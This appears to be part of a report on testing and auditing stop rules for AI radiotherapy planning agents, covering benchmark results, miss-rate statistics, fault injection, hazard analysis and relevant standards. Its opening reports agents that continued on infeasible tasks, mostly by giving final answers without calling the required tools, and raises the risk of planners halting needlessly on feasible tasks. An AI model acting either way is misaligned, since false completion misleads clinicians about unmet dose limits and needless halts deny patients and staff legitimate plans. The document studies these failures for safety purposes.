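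The agents had instructions to check whether the remaining tools were sufficient and to stop if they were not. The *false continue rate* is the share of infeasible tasks that an agent continued anyway. Averaged over four datasets, it ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers examined 100 cases in which an agent had continued. In 91 of them, the agent had given a final answer without calling any of the required tools. A rule that counts failed attempts would not catch these cases, because the agent appears to finish at once.

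Missing tools also seem easier to notice than conflicts. In AgentAbstain, models got both versions right in 67% of pairs with insufficient tools, but only 33% of pairs with conflicting constraints. OpenGray's results with Terra follow the same pattern, with perfect scores on missing structures and poor ones on overlap contradictions. An agent's false continue rate on FeasiGen's tasks may therefore underestimate how often it would continue when two dose goals conflict.

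Using one model to plan the task and judge whether it was feasible, and another to carry it out, greatly reduced the rate.

| Model | False continue rate alone | False continue rate as the planner in a pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6–17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8–19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 2.6–4.1% |

Cheng and colleagues suggest that planning first makes a missing tool easier to notice. That is plausible, but they tested the pairs only on infeasible tasks, where a pair that always stopped would score perfectly. The two models that stopped least often when working alone stopped most often as planners, so pairing may have made them more likely to stop on any task, including feasible ones.

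The study does not report false halts separately, even for single agents. In its combined score, a halt on a feasible task counts as a failure, the same as an unsuccessful attempt. For instance, GPT-5.5 failed to complete 49% of the original tasks, and that figure could include many false halts or none.

Two people checked a sample of 283 tasks labeled infeasible and confirmed the label for 268, or 94.7%. In eight of the other 15, a remaining tool could do the same job as the missing one; for example, an agent without a dictionary could still use a search engine. In two, the request already contained the information that the missing tool would have supplied. The reasons for the last five were unclear.

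If the sample is representative, about 55 of the 1,036 tasks were actually feasible. The most cautious pair continued on only about 28 tasks, so it must have halted on at least roughly half of the feasible ones. This estimate is rough, and some of those halts may be justified because the instructions discouraged workarounds. Measuring unnecessary halts directly would be simple, because every infeasible task has a feasible version, the original task with its tools restored. Three models have already completed each of these originals, so running the pairs on them would show how often they halt unnecessarily.

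## Evidence and rules for safety-critical use

Tests with known answers can reveal that a stop rule misses a certain kind of conflict. Before relying on the rule, a clinic also needs to know how often the rule is likely to miss a failure among the clinic's own patients. The strength of any claim about that rate depends first on how many independent cases the developers have tested.

### How many cases a claim needs

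Suppose a stop rule has caught all of *n* requests that it should have stopped. If its true miss rate were *r*, the chance of seeing no misses would be (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$r = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Cases without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

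For large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*. With one miss, a bound below 1% requires 473 cases, compared with 299 when there are no misses.

Only requests that should be stopped count towards *n*. If they make up 5% of all requests, a clinic would have to process about 6,000 requests to get 299 of them. Evidence about false halts builds up much faster, because it comes from the other 95% of requests.

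A system can therefore score perfectly on a small test and still have a high miss rate. OpenGray's checked script escalated all 30 requests with a missing structure, but its true miss rate for such requests could still be almost one in ten. It caught nine of the ten overlap contradictions, and the upper bound on its miss rate for those is 39%.

Running the same patient again doesn't add a new case. If the tumour's position makes a conflict hard to recognise, it does so in every run. With *m* runs on each of *k* patients, and a correlation ρ between runs on the same patient, the runs are worth roughly this many independent cases:

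$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Ten runs on each of 30 patients make 300 runs. If ρ is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 55 independent cases, and the upper bound on the miss rate when no misses are observed is about 5% instead of 1%. If every run on a patient gives the same result, they provide only as much information as 30 cases. Nusrat and Thind accounted for this by averaging repeated runs within each patient, then resampling patients to estimate their intervals. That method fails when a system makes no errors, because every resample also has no errors and the interval has zero width, but the formula for *r* still works.

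### Deliberate faults

Testers can cause failures deliberately instead of waiting for them, a method called fault injection. *Independent verification system for intracavitary brachytherapy* describes software that checks treatments in which a radioactive source travels through an applicator inside the body. None of the clinical plans contained a human error, so they could not show whether the software would catch one. The researchers therefore made plans with deliberate errors, and the software flagged them. One of its checks compares the time the source spends in the body with an estimate. The difference was 5.23% for a plan with stopping points far from the target, but at most 1.46% for the other faulty plans, so other checks probably caught those.

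The choice of faults limits what such a test can show. *Determining optimal transit dosimetry gamma parameter values* tested a system that measures radiation after it has passed through the patient, using five kinds of error chosen partly because each could change that measurement. The resulting detection rates provide little information about errors that leave the measurement unchanged.

For the example stop rule given earlier, a clinic could inject these faults:

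| Injected fault | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Only one of seven objectives reaches the planning software, so it calculates no dose | Halt as a planner fault the second time |
| The program closes after the fifth attempt and restarts | Keep the count at five and allow one more attempt |
| The language model's reply raises the spinal cord limit | Halt as out of scope |
| The request has a jaw limit that the voxel count rules out | Halt before the first attempt and attach the proof |
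| The physician does not answer the message | Pass the case to the duty physician at the deadline |
| The spinal cord outline is 5 mm out of place | Halt when checking the outlines |

The displaced outline is the hardest of these faults to catch because it makes every later dose check unreliable. A program could generate thousands of such faults overnight, but 299 slightly different displacements of one outline count as much closer to one test case than to 299. The resulting miss rate also applies only to the testers' mix of faults, which may differ from the mix that occurs in the clinic.

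### Replaying past cases

Replay gives the planner real requests from patients the clinic has already treated. If the clinic's old plan meets every core constraint, the request was feasible. Otherwise, its feasibility is unknown, because a better plan might have existed.

When Maniscalco and colleagues replayed 60 cases, their planner made five attempts at each, so the records show what stopping earlier would have lost. The planner reached its best score by the second attempt in 32 cases, so a limit of two would have given up some improvement in the other 28. The average score rose only from 84.0% at the first attempt to 86.0% at the fifth, but picking each patient's best attempt gave an average of 89.8%. Submitting the latest plan instead of the best one would therefore have lost most of the benefit of continuing.

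The results also depended on how the machine delivered the radiation. None of the 30 automated plans scored below the clinic's plan when the beams came from fixed directions, but 12 of 30 did when the beams rotated around the patient. So a stop rule tested only on fixed beams might look unnecessary.

When a physician relaxes an impossible request, the clinic's records may keep only the relaxed version. Replaying that version tests the planner on a request the physician has already fixed, so a clinic that wants to test its stop rule should recover the original limits wherever it can. Maniscalco and colleagues describe their cases as relatively standard and recommend testing harder ones, such as patients who have had radiotherapy before.

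### Running silently beside human planners

In silent running, the planner works on current patients while staff still treat them using human-made plans. *ARCHERY* (Aggarwal, Court and colleagues, 2023) sets out a trial of this kind in India, Jordan, Malaysia and South Africa. The trial tested the Radiation Planning Assistant, which outlines the areas to treat or protect and then makes a plan. The treating hospitals did not see the automated plans. Two experts independently reviewed each set of outlines, a third settled any disagreements, and software checked the doses.

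The protocol called for 330 patients with each of three cancers. If 95% of plans were acceptable, that number would give at least a 90% chance of showing that the true rate was above 90%. According to ecancer's *AI tool for radiotherapy can support the global effort* (2026), which announced results for two of the cancers, the software planned to a high standard in more than 95% of cervical cases and 85% of prostate cases. The announcement calls 85% suitable for routine use. But if "high standard" means the same as "acceptable" in the protocol, the prostate result fell short of the 90% that the trial set out to show.

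The trial was not designed to test a stop rule, and even a trial of its size, 330 plans, would give only modest evidence about one. If 5% of the plans were unacceptable, a rule should catch about 16, and catching all 16 would still leave an upper bound of 17% on the miss rate. If 15% were unacceptable, catching all of the roughly 50 such plans would lower the bound to 6%.

The scoring system would still be useful for testing halts. Reviewers could give an unacceptable plan a 2, or a 1 if clinical necessity made the deviation unavoidable. These scores would roughly separate a poor search from an infeasible request, although they depend on a physician's judgement, not a proof. A trial of a stop rule would also need the human and automated planners to use the same outlines. In *ARCHERY* the outlines could differ, so a successful human plan did not show that the software's request was feasible.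 The software should keep planning after each recorded halt, to reveal any false halts.

Silent running cannot show how people behave once the planner's output is used. In a 2021 study of prostate cancer by Chris McIntosh and colleagues, summarised by Hospital Healthcare, physicians chose between human and machine-made plans. They chose the machine's plan 83% of the time in a simulation, but only 61% of the time when the chosen plan would treat the patient. The researchers could not fully explain the drop. *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer* adds that reviewers had judged 89% of the machine's plans acceptable, so quality alone is unlikely to explain it. Physicians might also respond differently to a halt when a real patient is waiting. A clinic can find out only by introducing the stop rule for a small number of patients and observing how staff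 respond.

### Auditing the logs

Once a stop rule is in use, false halts are fairly easy to find. Each halt leaves a record, a person has already looked at the case, and the clinic can let the planner use the rest of its budget in the background to check whether the halt was needed. Missed failures are harder to find because they can look like any other completed plan.

In the earlier example with 1,000 requests, the rule halted 83 and let 917 continue, including five failures it missed. A physicist could review all 83 halted requests, but would have to thoroughly check a random sample of 413 of the other 917 to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the five missed failures. Software can find some missed failures without this sampling, such as submitted plans whose dose report shows an unmet core constraint. The random sample is mainly for failures that don't show in the report, such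 as a dose calculated on a wrong outline.

*Evidence-based design of a patient-specific quality assurance program* shows how a clinic can use its records of alarms to calculate how often an alarm from each method points to a real problem. The figure was 57% for a second dose calculation that used the planning scan and 76% for one that used a scan taken at treatment. For measurements of radiation passing through the patient, it ranged from 1% to 62%, depending on the type of failure. Combined methods did at least as well as any single method. These percentages correspond to the share of halts that are correct, but they don't show what share of real problems the methods missed.

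A low rate of manual intervention is also weak evidence of safety. The SAGE logs contain no interventions, although in four runs every attempt missed a goal. Logs can also be misleading about the type of failure. After the transfer fault in one of those runs, the software repeated the eighth attempt's dose figures for the ninth and tenth. Someone reading only those figures would have counted three failed plans instead of one failed plan and two attempts without a dose.

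Clinics can also use their records to test a claimed miss rate as cases arrive. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* uses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test to compare incident reports with experts' estimates of how often failures occur. If the developer of a stop rule claims a miss rate of 1%, and the clinic would be alarmed by 10%, the test starts with a score of 1. Each failure the rule catches multiplies the score by 0.90/0.99, and each one it misses multiplies it by 0.10/0.01, or 10. With the test's error rates set at 5%, a score above 19 favours 10%, and a score below 1/19 favours 1%. It takes 31 catches in a row to support the developer's claim over 10%, but two misses among the first 19 cases are enough to reject it.

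### A hazard analysis for a planner that never escalates

Developers can look for dangerous failures before any have happened. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists what could go wrong at each step and scores every possible failure. Huq, Fraass and colleagues (2016), in *The report of Task Group 100 of the AAPM*, adapted this method to radiotherapy for the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. Each failure gets three scores from 1 to 10, for how often it occurs (*O*), how severe it is (*S*) and how likely it is to go undetected (*D*). Their product is the risk priority number:

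$$\text{RPN}=O\times S\times D$$

A planner with no way to stop might submit a plan that leaves a core constraint unmet. If this happens on 3% of requests, occurrence scores 9. One deficient plan in OpenGray had a target D99 about 15% below its goal. An error of that size can seriously harm a patient, so severity also scores 9. Under the method, the team first assumes that no special checks are in place. If more than 20% of such plans would then go unnoticed, detection scores 10.

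| Safeguards | *O* | *S* | *D* | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 (3% of requests) | 9 | 10 (30% unnoticed) | 810 |
| Stop rule that catches 90% | 6 (0.3%) | 9 | 10 (30% unnoticed) | 540 |
| The same rule, and software that holds deficient plans | 6 (0.3%) | 9 | 4 (1% unnoticed) | 216 |

With these made-up rates, the two safeguards reduce the proportion of deficient plans reaching treatment by a factor of 300, from 9 in 1,000 to 3 in 100,000, but the risk priority number falls by less than a factor of four. Its scales are closer to logarithmic than linear, so it helps to rank failures but does not measure how much safer a change makes the planner.

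The same report ranks safeguards by how well they usually work. Interlocks and other physical or software barriers come first, labels and alarms are lower, and training comes last. A hold that prevents anyone from using a deficient plan is an interlock, so it ranks above a list of unmet goals attached to the plan, which is only a label.

*A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (Kisling, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) found 68 possible failures, with 113 causes, in an early version of the Radiation Planning Assistant. The safeguards included a simple form of escalation, in which two independent methods locate the point on which the beams are centred and the software flags the plan for human review if they disagree. With all the safeguards, the average risk priority number fell from 91 to 68 and the highest from 504 to 315.

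The team estimated that improvement by agreeing among themselves whether each safeguard would leave 20%, 50% or 80% of failures undetected, then recalculating the scores. They had tested the planner on about 500 scans, but most of the listed failures never occurred, so they also had to estimate how often those would happen. They gave an occurrence score of 1, meaning about 0.01%, to the planner setting a prescription different from the physician's. No occurrences in 500 cases would show only that the rate was below about 0.6%, which scores 7. With a 7, this failure's risk priority number would rise from 50 to 350, the highest on the list. The lower score may well be right, since copying a prescription is a simple task for software, but it is based on knowledge of the program, not on the tests. *Leveraging large language models for heuristic usability assessment of medical software* reports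 that the planner has been in clinical use for over a year, so its users may soon be able to replace some estimates with counts.

Physicians' failure to review a plan thoroughly scored 300 with and without the safeguards. At another clinic, ten physicists compared the planning checks with 46 high-risk failures. *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes* reports that the checks did not adequately cover five of them, including an incorrect review by a physician who was rushed or standing in for a colleague. Requiring a physician's approval is therefore not a good reason to leave out a stop rule.

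None of the highest-ranked or most severe failures in Kisling and colleagues' tables involves an infeasible request. A team can score only the failures it thinks of. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later analysis of the same planner listed 290 failures, though that analysis may have covered more of the workflow. Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed 62 hazard analyses and warn against comparing risk priority numbers between sites, because teams use different scales and work in different ways. They also found that most of the recommended safeguards added work for staff.

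Six of the 62 analyses used system theoretic process analysis, developed by Nancy Leveson, who helped investigate the Therac-25 accidents. The method examines each control action and the feedback the controller needs to choose it, so it suits stop rules well. An analyst who asked what information SAGE needed to write its "not feasible" flag could have discovered that nobody had given it the attempt count.

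### What standards and laws ask of a halt

Rules about halting may require manufacturers to let a person stop the system, or to make the system stop itself when nobody intervenes. A planner with a working cancel button meets the first requirement even if it would otherwise keep trying for hours.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to interrupt them. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and includes backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. Neither article specifies how many failed attempts should end a run. The Act takes effect in stages, so developers also have to check which duties already apply to their product.

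IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, is mainly about the second duty. It covers functions that bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there, and grades them by how reliably they must work. The stricter grades require failure rates too low to demonstrate with a few hundred test cases, so engineers also need evidence from how the system was designed and built. For a stop rule, this favours a short program that runs outside the language model and that engineers can analyse line by line.

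A system can also be dangerous when nothing in it has broken, a problem that ISO 21448 addresses for road vehicles. The Cruise taxi is an example, because its software moved the car as designed after misjudging the type of collision. A stop rule with a badly chosen limit would be a similar hazard in a planner. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. The five premises could outline a safety case for a stop rule, though the evidence would differ between planners.

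IEC 60601-1-10 and the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on closed-loop devices apply to equipment that measures something in the body and adjusts treatment in response, such as a self-adjusting insulin pump. Fallback modes are a central concern for these devices because a patient may still need treatment when the sensor fails. A radiotherapy planner that finishes its work days before treatment is not this kind of device, so its developers can borrow the idea of a fallback but should not assume that these documents cover their product.

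For cars, UN Regulation No. 157 requires that the driver be able to take over and that the car stop if nobody does. The newer UN rules for fully driverless cars were not yet in force in early December 2026, and objections were possible until the end of January 2027.

### When a change needs new tests

Replacing a language model can change when a planner escalates, even if every other part stays the same. Changing the instructions can matter as much. While developing OpenGray, Nusrat and Thind automatically rejected plans with a very high maximum dose or a very low target dose. Three language models produced 46 rejected plans in 150 runs when their instructions omitted these rules, but 7 in 149 when the instructions included them. A clinic should therefore treat an edit to the instructions as a change to the planner.

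| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Language model, model version or instructions | All feasible and impossible test cases, then silent running |
| Software that counts attempts or holds plans | Fault injection |
| Optimiser or dose calculation | Replay, including requests with stored plans |
| New type of tumour or new dose limits | Hazard analysis and all of the above |

Keeping the stop rule outside the model reduces the risk of switching to a new model, but the rule still needs to be tested with that model. If the new model usually succeeds on its first attempt, a limit of six attempts may waste time on requests that are almost certainly infeasible. If it improves more slowly but reaches better plans, the old stall limit may stop it too soon.

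Running the old and new versions on the same cases makes the comparison quicker, because physicians need to review only the decisions that differ. If the old version correctly stopped 299 independent requests and the new one stops them all too, the clinic can be 95% confident that the new version would miss fewer than 1% of similar requests. This holds only if the developers did not use those cases to tune the new version.

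Suppliers sometimes change a model without notice. Nusrat and Thind used a commercial model over the internet and could not independently verify which version they were using. A clinic in that position could ask its supplier to keep the version fixed and could also run a small set of test cases every morning. Thirty cases would have a 96% chance of revealing a change that affected one decision in ten, but only a 26% chance of revealing one that affected one in a hundred.
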